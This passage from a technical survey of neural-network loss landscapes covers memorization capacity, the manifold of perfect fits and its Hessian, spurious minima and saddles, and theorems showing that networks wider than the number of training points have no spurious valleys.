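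The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, with individual models between 2.86 and 3.94. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, an increase of about 9 percent. The largest model in their table, with 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. It therefore used about 190 parameters per string, or three per token. These results give no evidence that training produces the kind of packing that Vardi and colleagues use.

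The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and a different family of transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. All such measurements are lower bounds on what the architecture can hold, because gradient descent may not find the best parameters. Morris and colleagues note this about their own measurement.

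### Fits that training does not find

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) contains a clear case of this. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen language model. On several models, the adapter stored nothing measurable from the largest set of random sequences within 16,000 training steps, although the capacity estimates for those models come from smaller sets. Weights that store a small set still store it when more sequences join the dataset, so better weights existed and training did not reach them in time. (The measure also ignores sequences that are only partly learned.)

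Networks can fail to fit their training data even when training runs until it reaches a minimum. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained image and tabular classifiers on growing samples to find the largest one that each could fit perfectly. They checked that every run had ended at a minimum, with a small gradient, a stable loss and no negative Hessian eigenvalues, and they retried failures three times from new random seeds. The networks often fitted far fewer samples than they had parameters, though convolutional networks fitted more correctly labelled images than they had parameters. Stochastic gradient descent fitted larger samples than full-batch gradient descent did on the same architecture, so solutions that fit those samples existed, but full-batch gradient descent didn't find them.

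The constructions are of little use for training. Ge and colleagues call the one by Yun and colleagues "delicate" and say it is unclear whether gradient descent can find it. Yun and colleagues prove that if SGD starts within a small enough distance ε of a perfect fit, it quickly reaches a loss of order ε⁴. Their theorem doesn't rule out oscillation or divergence after that, and a random start is unlikely to be so close. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can ever fit n points with far fewer than n parameters.

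Extra layers can make training harder even when many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. Chen and Moore point out that a whole ReLU layer can get stuck at zero, like the single neuron in the earlier toy example, if all its neurons receive negative inputs on every training point. Gradient descent can still adjust the later layers, but they receive only zeros, whatever the input, so the best they can do under the squared loss is predict the average label.

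## The loss surface of mildly overparameterized networks

When p exceeds n by only a constant factor, theorists understand the bottom of the loss surface much better than the rest of it. Cooper proved in 2018 that the parameter vectors with zero loss, if any exist, almost always form a smooth surface of dimension p − bn. The running example at width 100 has 20,301 parameters and 10,000 training points, so its perfect fits, if any, form a 10,301-dimensional surface.

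Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. From close enough, a manifold looks like flat space, as a circle looks like a line.

### The manifold of perfect fits

As before, let F map a parameter vector θ to the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs, and let y be the list of labels. The set M of perfect fits contains every θ that satisfies the bn equations F(θ) = y. The proof shows that these equations are almost always independent, in which case each one removes one dimension and M has dimension p − bn.

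1. Let J(θ) be the Jacobian of F, the bn × p matrix of its first derivatives. Each row is the gradient of one equation, so the equations are independent near θ if J(θ) has rank bn.
2. Call y a regular value if J(θ) has rank bn at every θ in M. A list of labels that no θ can produce counts as regular too, because there is nothing to check.
3. Sard's theorem, which earlier limited what networks with p < bn can fit, also covers p ≥ bn. If F is smooth, the values that are not regular have zero volume. So labels drawn from a continuous distribution are regular with probability one, and an arbitrarily small change makes any other labels regular.
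4. If y is regular, the implicit function theorem applies at every point of M. Near that point, bn of the parameters are smooth functions of the other p − bn. Those p − bn free parameters serve as coordinates on M, so M is a manifold of that dimension.

The earlier toy network with two weights shows that M can fail to be a manifold. Its output on x = 1 is F(v, w) = vw, and its Jacobian (w, v) has rank one everywhere except at the origin, so F(0, 0) = 0 is the only value that isn't regular. The perfect fits form a smooth hyperbola when the label is 1, but when it is 0 they form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, so M isn't a manifold there. Changing the label from 0 to 0.001 removes the crossing. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) plots a zero-loss set with a singular point of this kind.

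The Hessian on M follows from a short calculation. Write r = F(θ) − y for the list of errors, so that L = ‖r‖². Then

∇L = 2Jᵀr and Hessian(L) = 2JᵀJ + 2 Σ r_i ∇²F_i.

On M every error r_i is zero, so the Hessian is 2JᵀJ. This matrix has the same rank as J and no negative eigenvalues. The Hessian therefore has bn positive eigenvalues and p − bn zero eigenvalues (10,000 and 10,301 in the running example). The zero eigenvalues correspond to the directions tangent to M.

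Cooper notes that this agrees with measurements on trained networks, where most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero, some are positive, and a few are slightly negative. The negative eigenvalues are consistent with the theorem because they can come only from the second term, which vanishes when the fit is exact, and training usually stops a little short of an exact fit.

The flat directions matter for training because the loss is the same at every point on M. Musat proved that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to M as the parameters approach it, so a very small weight decay can determine the movement along M. In one demonstration, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1) and first move to about (0, 2), which fits the example. Weight decay then moves them along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1), which is the fit with the smallest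 weights and also happens to add any two numbers correctly.

Adding neurons increases the dimension of M, but the number of conditions that define M stays at bn. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) derives a measure of task difficulty from this number. The measure is the smallest dimension at which a random plane in parameter space meets the solution set M with probability one. If M were flat, this dimension would be 10,000 in the running example at any width. It can be larger if M is curved, and it is p if M is bounded.

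### When the theorem applies

The theorem needs a smooth activation, which Musat specifies as one with p − bn + 1 continuous derivatives, or 10,302 in the running example. Tanh and sigmoid have infinitely many, but ReLU has no first derivative at zero. A ReLU network is still smooth inside each region of parameter space where no neuron switches on or off at any training point, so the argument applies within each region, but M can have kinks at the boundaries.

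"Almost always" here means for almost every choice of real-valued labels. Classification targets are usually zeros and ones, and Sard's theorem does not rule out that such a list is one of the exceptions, as the label 0 was in the toy example. For a particular classification dataset, the theorem about the loss surface may hold only after a tiny change to the targets.

Cooper points out that the result holds for |f(x_i) − y_i| raised to any power of at least 1, because all these losses are zero at the same parameters. The eigenvalue count, however, is specific to the squared loss. With the fourth power, for example, the whole Hessian is zero on M.

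The theorem does not apply to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The formula that networks use to compute these probabilities always gives numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so the loss is positive at every parameter vector and M is empty. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its output layer by larger and larger constants brings the loss closer to zero, but the loss never reaches it.

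Even under the squared loss, M can be empty. Whether a perfect fit exists is a separate question, which the memorization constructions answer. The 2018 paper proves that M is nonempty when the last hidden layer has n neurons, but Cooper expects this to hold at much smaller widths.

### Critical points that do not fit the data

The manifold theorem does not cover critical points with positive loss, but the formula ∇L = 2Jᵀr restricts where they can occur. If J has rank bn, then Jᵀr = 0 only when r = 0. A differentiable critical point where J has full rank is therefore a global minimum, which Karhadkar and colleagues state as a lemma. This means training can get stuck at a differentiable point only where J has rank less than bn.

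In 2020, Cooper described two explicit families of such points, the star locus and the core locus. They require at least three weight layers and a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0, such as tanh. They exist at every width, whether or not the network is overparameterized.

To construct a point in the star locus, choose a hidden layer k. Set its weight matrix to zero, along with the constants in layer k and in every later hidden layer. Set the output weights to zero and the output constant to the mean label. The network now predicts the mean label for every input, and every first derivative of the loss is zero:

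- The hidden weights and constants have no effect, because the output weights are zero.
- The output weights have no effect either, because layer k outputs σ(0) = 0 for every input, and so does every layer after it.
- The derivative with respect to the output constant c is 2 Σ (c − y_i), which is zero exactly when c is the mean label. (The paper prints the sum of the labels here, but its proof needs the mean.)

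This family is large. In the running example at width 100, setting the second hidden layer's weights and constants to zero leaves all 10,100 parameters of the first layer free. The star locus therefore has 10,100 dimensions, nearly as many as the 10,301 of M. The balance shifts as the network widens. At width 1,000, the star locus is 103,001 dimensions short of the full parameter space, whereas M is still only 10,000 short. (Cooper's general formula for the dimension of the star locus, (ℓ − 3)m² + (a + 1)m, is correct only for widths up to a + 1.)

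Training can probably escape most points in the star locus. Changing the output weights and the weights of layer k together has a second-order effect on the loss, and reversing the change to the output weights reverses the sign of that effect. Unless the effect sums to zero over the training set, one of the two directions lowers the loss, so the Hessian has the negative eigenvalue that the known escape theorems require.

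In the core locus, two hidden weight matrices are zero instead of one. Changing the prediction for one input relative to another now takes simultaneous changes in at least three matrices, so the second-order effects vanish too. The only curvature left comes from the output constants, which give b eigenvalues equal to 2n, and all the other eigenvalues are zero. Cooper counts one nonzero eigenvalue, which is right for a single output. In the running example, the core is one point, with 20,300 zero eigenvalues. With three or more hidden layers, the core has positive dimension.

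The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues in the core, so the known escape theorems do not apply there. A saddle with no negative eigenvalue can trap gradient flow. Cooper gives the example x³ + y³, whose Hessian at the origin is zero. The origin is not a minimum, because the function decreases if x or y becomes negative, but gradient flow from any point with x and y both positive converges to it. Cooper knew of no proof that the core cannot trap training in the same way, and there is also no proof that it does.

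### Quadratic activations

Ge and colleagues proved that, for one special kind of network, every point with positive loss has a direction of negative curvature. Their proof is short enough to give almost in full.

The network has one hidden layer with m neurons and computes Σ s_i(w_i · x)². Half of the output weights s_i are fixed at 1 and half at −1, and training changes only the vectors w_i. The width is m = 2a + 2. Let δ_j be the error on training point j, take (1/4n) Σ δ_j² as the loss, and collect the errors in the a × a matrix

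R = (1/n) Σ δ_j x_j x_jᵀ.

Suppose R is not zero, and let z be a unit eigenvector of R whose eigenvalue λ has the largest absolute value. First suppose λ is negative. There are a + 1 neurons with s_i = 1, but their weight vectors have only a entries, so the vectors are linearly dependent. We can therefore choose numbers c_i with Σ c_i w_i = 0 and Σ c_i² = 1.

Now move each of these neurons a small distance in the direction c_i z. To first order, the output on an input x changes in proportion to

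Σ c_i(w_i · x)(z · x) = (z · x)(Σ c_i w_i) · x = 0.

The first-order changes therefore cancel on every input, leaving only the second-order change. The second derivative of the loss along this direction is Σ c_i² zᵀRz = λ, so the loss decreases if λ is negative. If λ is positive, the same argument with the neurons that have s_i = −1 gives a second derivative of −λ, and the loss decreases along that direction instead.

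The argument fails only when R = 0. If n is at most a(a + 1)/2 and the inputs are in general position, the matrices x_j x_jᵀ are linearly independent, so R = 0 implies that every error δ_j is zero. Every critical point with positive loss is therefore a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, and nothing like the core locus exists. Gradient descent with occasional random perturbations and a small penalty on the weights then gets arbitrarily close to a perfect fit.

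With 100 inputs, this covers up to 5,050 training points using 202 neurons and 20,200 trained weights, or four per point. To fit more data, Ge and colleagues put an untrained random layer in front, whose neurons raise their inputs to a fixed power. This layer needs a width of order √n, where n is the number of training points. For 10,000 points, it needs at least 141 outputs, so that 141 × 142/2 exceeds 10,000. The trained layer then has 284 neurons and 40,044 weights. The main version of this theorem also adds a little random noise to the inputs.

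This puts the result in the mild regime, with arbitrary labels and a finite training set. But it applies only to a network that nobody uses, with power functions as activations, fixed output weights and only one trained layer. The proof depends on all of these restrictions, because with a quadratic activation the errors affect the curvature only through a single a × a matrix, and the ReLU has no such structure.

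### Most regions of a ReLU network

For ReLU networks, Karhadkar and colleagues ask how often the Jacobian loses rank. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, a table of zeros and ones can record which neurons are active on which training points. The hidden weights that produce the same table form an activation region. Within a region, the network's output is linear in the hidden weights.

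If no output weight is zero and the inputs are generic, the table alone determines whether the Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights has full rank, so the problem reduces to counting the tables that give full rank. Choosing a table at random means flipping a coin for each entry, and an m × m table chosen this way is singular with probability at most about 2^(−m/2). Karhadkar and colleagues conclude that if am ≥ n and m is at least of order log(n/(εa)), at most a fraction ε of the regions contain bad differentiable critical points with nonzero output weights. They prove a similar result for deeper networks.

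The theorem's weakness is that "most regions" includes empty regions, because many tables correspond to no weights. With 100 inputs and 10,000 points in general position, a single neuron has about 10³⁰¹⁰ conceivable activity patterns but can produce only about 10²⁴⁰ of them. The bad tables, though a minority, could in principle include every table that occurs. Every pattern is possible only when a is at least n, and in that case the theorem does describe most of the regions that exist. Karhadkar and colleagues also bound the total volume of the bad regions, which avoids this problem but requires further assumptions about the data.

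For one-dimensional inputs, the regions that exist can be listed. At a width of order n log(n/ε), all but a fraction ε of them have no bad local minima, even at the kinks in the loss. If enough output weights have each sign, most regions also contain parameters that fit the data perfectly, and these form a flat set with n fewer dimensions than the full parameter space. This result is the ReLU counterpart of Cooper's dimension count, but it requires more neurons than data points.

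These results don't establish how likely gradient descent is to enter one of the remaining regions. The theorem counts regions, but training starts from a random point and then moves through many of them.

### What happens to old minima when neurons are added

The critical points of a smaller network remain when neurons are added. Suppose a network with one hidden layer is at a critical point, and we replace one neuron by several copies with the same input weights. If we divide its output weight v among the copies as λ₁v, λ₂v and so on, with the λ's adding up to 1, the function is unchanged and the new point is also critical. Since the λ's can vary, each critical point of the narrow network becomes a continuous family of critical points with the same loss in the wide one.

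Şimşek and colleagues count these families. Suppose a task needs two hidden neurons and has one solution apart from swapping them. A network with two hidden neurons then has two isolated global minima. A third neuron can be added in two ways without changing the function. It can have an output weight of zero and arbitrary input weights, which gives six flat sets, one for each ordering of the three neurons. Or it can copy the input weights of one of the original neurons and split that neuron's output weight with it, which gives six more. These 12 sets join into one connected set. For a task that needs three neurons, a network with four has 60 such sets.

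Bad critical points of narrower networks multiply in the same way. Their families far outnumber those of global minima when only a few neurons are added, and the reverse is true when many are added. This fits the same paper's experiments, in which much wider students trained more reliably. But counting these families is at best a rough guide to where training ends up, since it ignores how much of the parameter space leads to each one. The count also covers all the perfect fits only when there is unlimited data covering the whole input space. A finite training set can allow many others, because the network only needs to match the labels at n points.

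Whether the copies of a spurious minimum remain minima depends on the curvature of the neuron that was split. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) settles most cases for smooth activations and finite training sets. For a neuron with input weights w and output weight v, the paper defines the "inner Hessian"

H = v Σ r_k σ″(w · x_k) x_k x_kᵀ,

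where r_k is the error on training point k. If we move the copies by small amounts Δ_j with Σ λ_jΔ_j = 0, their first-order effects on the output cancel. The leading change in the loss is then ½ Σ λ_j Δ_jᵀHΔ_j.

Suppose H is positive definite, meaning that ΔᵀHΔ is positive for every nonzero Δ. When all the λ's are positive, every such move raises the loss, and Ding and colleagues prove that the wide network has a local minimum there. Otherwise the point is a saddle. If H is negative definite, the minima are the points with one positive λ and all the others negative. Every copy is a saddle if H has eigenvalues of both signs or if the point being copied is itself a saddle.

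So a spurious minimum of a narrow network can survive at every larger width, including widths far beyond n, but as part of a flat family that also contains saddles. The parameters could move along this family at constant loss to a saddle, from which the loss can decrease, but gradient descent does not drive them along it because the gradient is zero everywhere on it.

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) looked for these families in practice. Between 10 and 30 percent of their training runs with small networks ended in one when the hidden layer had no constants, but almost none of the families contained minima when constants were included.

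They also found a different obstacle, channels that run alongside the families. In many runs, the input weights of two neurons slowly became equal while their output weights grew without limit in opposite directions. The loss kept decreasing, but so slowly that the run seemed to have reached a flat minimum. The pair of neurons approximates a derivative of the activation, much as the pairs in Bubeck and colleagues' memorization construction do. Training reached these channels with substantial probability on every dataset they tested, and more often when the target function was rough.

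The usual picture of training is that the parameters settle at a critical point. For smooth losses, gradient flow either converges to a critical point or diverges to infinity, and Cooper expected it not to diverge under the squared loss. But if Martinelli and colleagues are right that their channels lead to minima at infinity, a complete list of critical points would still omit some of the minima that training approaches.

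### Spurious minima in teacher-student problems

The best-known negative results use a teacher network and average the loss over Gaussian inputs. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies teachers with orthonormal weight vectors and students of the same width. It gives a computer-assisted proof that the loss has spurious local minima for every width from 6 to 20, in arbitrarily high input dimension. In the paper's experiments, training often ended at such minima, and more often as the networks grew. Making the student slightly wider than the teacher made this much less common.

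Huang and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments with a 17-neuron teacher were described earlier, explain why training gets stuck in the bad minima. Some student neurons point against the teacher's, and the rest adjust their size and direction to compensate. This cancels the gradient, so the misdirected neurons never turn around. In one test, a network at such a minimum returned to it after all the weights were nudged. When the researchers added an inactive neuron before nudging the weights, the network escaped.

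The few bad minima found in wider students arise only in the wider network and are not copies of a narrower network's minima with neurons added. Showing that the narrower network's minima become saddles therefore does not rule out bad minima in the wider network, since new ones can appear when neurons are added.

Extra width does not always remove spurious local minima. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU neurons, with unit weight vectors at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. They proved that the loss has a spurious local minimum with positive output weights for every student with three or more neurons, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. The construction starts with a spurious minimum at width three and splits one of its neurons into enough copies to reach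 the student's width.

Minima of this kind disappear when teacher and student both have a skip connection, a trainable linear term that connects the input directly to the output. Since max(z, 0) = |z|/2 + z/2, the linear term can absorb the z/2 part of every neuron and leave a network of absolute values, which is easier to analyze. If the teacher has positive output weights and its weight vectors lie in a plane, then a student at least as wide as the teacher has no spurious local minimum with nonnegative output weights. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that this holds even when the weight vectors do not lie in a plane.

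These results measure width relative to a teacher rather than to n, so they do not contradict anything about the mild regime. For finite training sets, Zimmermann and colleagues obtain a weaker guarantee. It covers only minima that are the lowest points within a fixed distance, and the inputs must be close to Gaussian, with the required closeness depending on that distance. It is an open question whether ordinary spurious minima can exist on a finite training set even with the skip connection.

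## The loss surface when width exceeds the number of data points

A spurious local minimum of a narrow network can persist at every larger width, so width alone does not guarantee that every local minimum is global. But once the last hidden layer has n neurons, where n is the number of data points, almost every point in parameter space is connected to a perfect fit by a straight line along which the loss decreases. The proof is mostly linear algebra.

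### Fitting the data with the last layer alone

Let h_i be the vector of the last hidden layer's m outputs on training point x_i. Write V for the matrix of output weights and c for the output constants, so that

L = Σ ‖V h_i + c − y_i‖².

1. Freeze all the hidden layers. The vectors h_i are now fixed, so the loss is a quadratic function of V and c. It is convex at any depth and for any activation. The remaining problem is linear regression with the h_i as inputs.
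2. Let H be the m × n matrix whose columns are the h_i. If these columns are linearly independent, the equations V h_i + c = y_i have a solution for any labels, and the output layer alone can fit the data. The columns have m entries each, so n of them can be independent only if m ≥ n.
3. Suppose the activation is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Take any n rows of H. Their determinant is an analytic function of the hidden weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. A single choice of hidden weights with a nonzero determinant therefore proves that independence holds almost everywhere.
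4. From a point where the columns are independent, move V and c in a straight line towards a perfect fit. After a fraction t of the way, every error has shrunk by the factor 1 − t, so the loss is (1 − t)² times its starting value.

For step 3, *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) constructs suitable weights for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The construction orders the training points and makes the sigmoids so steep that neuron j outputs almost zero on every point after the j-th, but not on the j-th point itself. The matrix is then nearly triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so its determinant is not zero. The n-neuron memorization construction used a similar triangular structure.

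The case n = m = 2 can be worked by hand. Take a network with one input, no constants and the activation e^z, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Let the training inputs be 1 and 2, with labels 1 and 3. A neuron with input weight w outputs u on the first point and u² on the second, where u = e^w. The determinant of H is

u₁u₂² − u₂u₁² = u₁u₂(u₂ − u₁),

which is zero only if the two neurons have the same input weight. These exceptional weights form a line in the (w₁, w₂) plane, and a line has no area.

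Off that line, for example at u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, the neurons output (1, 1) and (2, 4), and output weights of −1 and 1 fit both labels. If the output weights follow a straight path from zero to these values, the predictions after a fraction t of the path are t and 3t, and the loss is 10(1 − t)². At u₁ = u₂ = 1, which is on the line, both neurons output (1, 1), so the two predictions are always equal and no choice of output weights brings the loss below 2.

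Step 3 depends on the activation. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) points out that the powers σ(z) = z^k fail in this small example. Each neuron outputs w^k times the same pair of numbers, so the rows of H are proportional and its determinant is zero for all weights.

### Why the threshold is at n

The condition concerns width, and a large parameter count does not replace it. At width 100, the running example (100 inputs, one output, two hidden layers and 10,000 training points) has about two parameters per training point. But its matrix H is 100 × 10,000, so at most 100 of the columns can be independent, and the output layer alone cannot fit arbitrary labels. (An output constant acts like one more neuron that always outputs 1, so a network that has one needs only n − 1 neurons.)

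Below the threshold, the loss surface can have strict spurious local minima, where every small change of the parameters raises the loss. Li and colleagues prove that, for any n distinct numbers as inputs, some choice of labels and some network with n − 1 hidden neurons and no output constant produce such a minimum. This rules out a general guarantee at smaller widths. But they chose the labels and the network to suit the proof, so the theorem isn't evidence that narrower networks usually have such minima.

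### From descending lines to valleys

The straight lines start from almost every point, which is enough to rule out spurious valleys. The set of all parameters with loss below some level α is open, so each of its connected pieces has positive volume. Each piece therefore contains a point where the columns of H are independent, and the loss descends to zero along the line from that point, which stays inside the piece.

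Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, deal with the exceptional points directly for networks with one hidden layer. If the columns of H are dependent and m ≥ n, some neurons are redundant on the training points. The other neurons can gradually take over their contribution without changing any prediction, until the redundant neurons' output weights are zero. Their input weights can then change freely without affecting the loss. Once the neurons' outputs are varied enough, the path follows a straight line along which the loss falls. The loss never increases along the path, although it may stay constant for a long stretch at the start.

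These arguments don't cover deep networks with piecewise linear activations, because the determinant in step 3 is not analytic for them. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) covers these networks with a longer version of the same construction. Its results for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero, require fewer wide layers than its results for ReLU.

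| Source | Network and activation | Width condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Any depth, convolutional layers allowed; sigmoid or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | At least n hidden neurons, in any layers, connected directly to the output | No spurious valleys; no strict spurious local minima |
| Venturi and colleagues | One hidden layer; any continuous activation | m ≥ n | No spurious valleys |
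| Li and colleagues | Fully connected, any depth; any continuous activation | Last hidden layer ≥ n | No bounded spurious basins; no strict spurious local minima |
| Nguyen | Fully connected, any depth; leaky ReLU | Some hidden layer ≥ n, with later layers steadily narrowing | No spurious valleys |
| Nguyen | Same | First hidden layer ≥ 2n, with later layers steadily narrowing | Connected sublevel sets |
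| Nguyen | Fully connected, any depth; ReLU | Every hidden layer ≥ n, or ≥ 2n | No spurious valleys, or connected sublevel sets |

All four papers allow arbitrary labels and convex losses other than the squared loss. For cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, "no spurious valleys" means that every valley contains points where the loss is arbitrarily close to zero. The conditions on the inputs are mild. For deep fully connected networks, Nguyen requires only that the inputs be distinct, while Li and colleagues require one coordinate in which all the inputs differ. For softplus, Nguyen and colleagues also restrict how the neurons connect.

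Li and colleagues allow the widest range of activations for deep networks, but their conclusion is the weakest in the table. They define a basin as a closed, bounded set of parameters surrounded by higher loss. ReLU networks have no such basins at any width, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling gives a path of constant loss from every point out to infinity. Venturi and colleagues note that the same symmetry rules out strict minima. The theorem of Li and colleagues therefore adds nothing for ReLU networks, for which the useful results are the others in the table.

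### Connected sublevel sets

A sublevel set contains all parameters with loss at or below a given level. If it is connected, any two points in it can be joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds that level. Connectedness is stronger than having no spurious valleys, which allows several separate valleys as long as each reaches the global minimum.

The toy loss (1 − vw)² shows the difference. It is zero on the hyperbola vw = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Every valley reaches zero loss, but any path between the branches must cross a ridge of height 1. With a second neuron, the loss is zero wherever v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 1, and a path can avoid the ridge. If the input weights and the output weights both equal (cos φ, sin φ), the loss stays at zero as φ turns from 0 to 180 degrees, and both weights of the first neuron go from 1 to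 −1.

Here n is 1, and doubling the width from n to 2n connects the two valleys. Nguyen's proof uses the extra neurons similarly. With 2n neurons in the first hidden layer, n of them can produce the network's outputs on the training points. The other n have outgoing weights of zero, so their input weights can change without affecting the loss. Swapping the roles of the two groups makes it possible to turn the first layer of one solution into the first layer of another. The running example with ReLU activations just meets Nguyen's condition at width 20,000, which is exactly 2n, so all its perfect fits belong to one connected set.

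Experiments suggest that connections exist at far smaller widths. Nguyen cites two groups who in 2018 joined separately found minima of convolutional networks by paths along which the loss stayed about the same. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli, 2021) proves that solutions are connected if the last two hidden layers have of order √n neurons and the features in the intermediate layers satisfy generic conditions. In the running example, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 neurons instead of 20,000. If certain subsets of the features at each layer are linearly separable, the result needs no overparameterization. But these theorems only connect solutions whose features meet these conditions, so they do not exclude spurious valleys elsewhere on the surface.

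### Flat local minima remain

The idea behind these theorems is older than deep learning. In 1995, Yu and Chen stated in *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation learning* that a network with one hidden layer and more neurons than training points has no spurious local minima. Li and colleagues note that for decades nobody managed to extend this to deep networks.

The claim that sufficiently wide networks have no spurious local minima is false in general. Ding, Li and Sun proved in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) that, for generic inputs and a very large class of activations, some labels create spurious local minima however wide the network is.

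A point where the columns of H are dependent can still be a local minimum, even if a small change to the hidden weights makes them independent and the loss then decreases along a straight line to a perfect fit. The small change may raise the loss, and the perfect fit may be far away. The loss may therefore fall below its original value only after the parameters have left the neighbourhood of the starting point.

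A third training point turns the earlier example into a case of this. Let the inputs be 1, 2 and 3, with labels 0, 3 and 0. Give all m neurons the input weight 0 and positive output weights that add up to 1. Every prediction is 1, the errors r_k are 1, −2 and 1, and the loss is 6. Now change all the weights, keeping the output weights v_i positive, and write u_i = e^(w_i) for the new input weights w_i. If d_k is the change in the k-th prediction, the new loss is

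Σ (r_k + d_k)² = 6 + 2 Σ r_k d_k + Σ d_k².

The errors add up to zero, so the middle sum is

Σ r_k d_k = Σ v_i(u_i − 2u_i² + u_i³) = Σ v_i u_i(1 − u_i)²,

which is never negative. The loss cannot fall below 6 while the output weights stay positive, so the original point is a local minimum. This holds for every m, even a million neurons for three training points. The minimum is one of the split-neuron minima that Ding and colleagues classified.

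It is nevertheless spurious once m is at least 3. With u = 1, 2 and 3, the output weights −7.5, 6 and −1.5 fit all three labels exactly. There is even a path to this fit along which the loss never rises:

1. Transfer all the output weight to the first neuron. The loss stays at 6.
2. Change the input weights of two of the other neurons until their values of u are 2 and 3. Their output weights are zero, so the loss still doesn't change.
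3. Move the output weights in a straight line to −7.5, 6 and −1.5. The loss falls as 6(1 − t)².

The surface therefore has spurious local minima but no spurious valley around them. Gradient descent doesn't follow this path, because the gradient is zero at the starting point and throughout step 1. Gradient flow that starts close enough to one of these minima stays close to it, so a set of starting points with positive volume leads to a loss of 6. Such starts may be rare in a wide network, since the chance that all the output weights start positive is 2^(−m) if each is equally likely to be positive or negative. But this doesn't rule out training entering the region later.

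For the ReLU, a spurious minimum is even easier to find. If the last hidden layer outputs zero on all the training points, and still does after any small change to the weights, then setting the output constant to the mean label gives a spurious minimum at any width. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves a less extreme result, that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many local minima for almost all practical datasets.

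### How many directions are flat

Li and colleagues proved that a spurious local minimum of a wide network cannot be strict, so there are points arbitrarily close to it with the same loss. Cooper concludes that the minimum cannot be isolated either, because those points are also local minima when they are close enough to it. Otherwise, there would be points with lower loss arbitrarily close to them, and therefore arbitrarily close to the original minimum, which is impossible.

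Cooper also counts flat directions. The output layer has (m + 1)b parameters. With the hidden layers fixed, these parameters affect the loss only through bn predictions, each of which depends on them linearly. So there are at least

(m + 1)b − bn = (m + 1 − n)b

independent directions in which the output layer can move, over any distance, without changing any prediction. In the running example at width 20,000, this gives 10,001 directions. Cooper states the bound for critical points, but the same count works at every parameter vector.

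10,001 is small compared with the network's 402,060,001 parameters. A perfect fit, by comparison, generically has 402,050,001 flat directions along the zero-loss manifold.

Cooper's paper also includes the corollary that the Hessian has at least (m + 1 − n)b zero eigenvalues at every critical point. This is correct at local minima, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but the proof does not work for saddles. For example, x² − y² is zero along the line x = y, yet its Hessian at the origin has no zero eigenvalue.

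The same function, x² − y², shows why Cooper could not settle whether very wide networks have isolated saddles. It is constant along the line x = y, but its gradient is zero only at the origin, so the saddle there is isolated. A wide network's loss is also constant in at least (m + 1 − n)b directions from a saddle, but the gradient with respect to the hidden weights may become nonzero as soon as the output weights change. Cooper found no argument that rules this out.

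### Regression on nearly arbitrary features

The last-layer argument only requires that the hidden layers' outputs on the n training points be linearly independent, which random weights almost always achieve. The features don't have to be relevant to the task. In effect, the theorem is about linear regression with at least as many features as data points.

Venturi and colleagues describe their own result for m ≥ n as an illustration of the danger of studying overparameterized networks on finite training sets, because the proof "bypasses all the geometric and algebraic properties" that matter with unlimited data. In that setting, no width can exceed the number of data points. For ReLU or sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and at least two inputs, they prove that for every width, some data distribution creates arbitrarily bad spurious valleys.

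Those distributions are worst cases. For ReLU networks with random hidden weights and a sufficiently regular target function, Venturi and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, adjusting only the output weights can bring the loss to within roughly 1/m of the best possible value. This bound does not depend on n, which suggests that the bad valleys in typical problems lie at low loss even when the width is much smaller than the number of data points.

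Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the hidden layers matter in practice. They connected 50,000 hidden neurons of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, directly to the output, one for each CIFAR-10 training image. With softplus activations, training only the output weights on top of random hidden layers reached 100 percent training accuracy, as the theory predicts, but only 55.39 percent test accuracy. Training the whole network with SGD also reached 100 percent training accuracy, with 86.76 percent test accuracy. Ordinary training evidently finds different perfect fits from those at the end of the straight lines.

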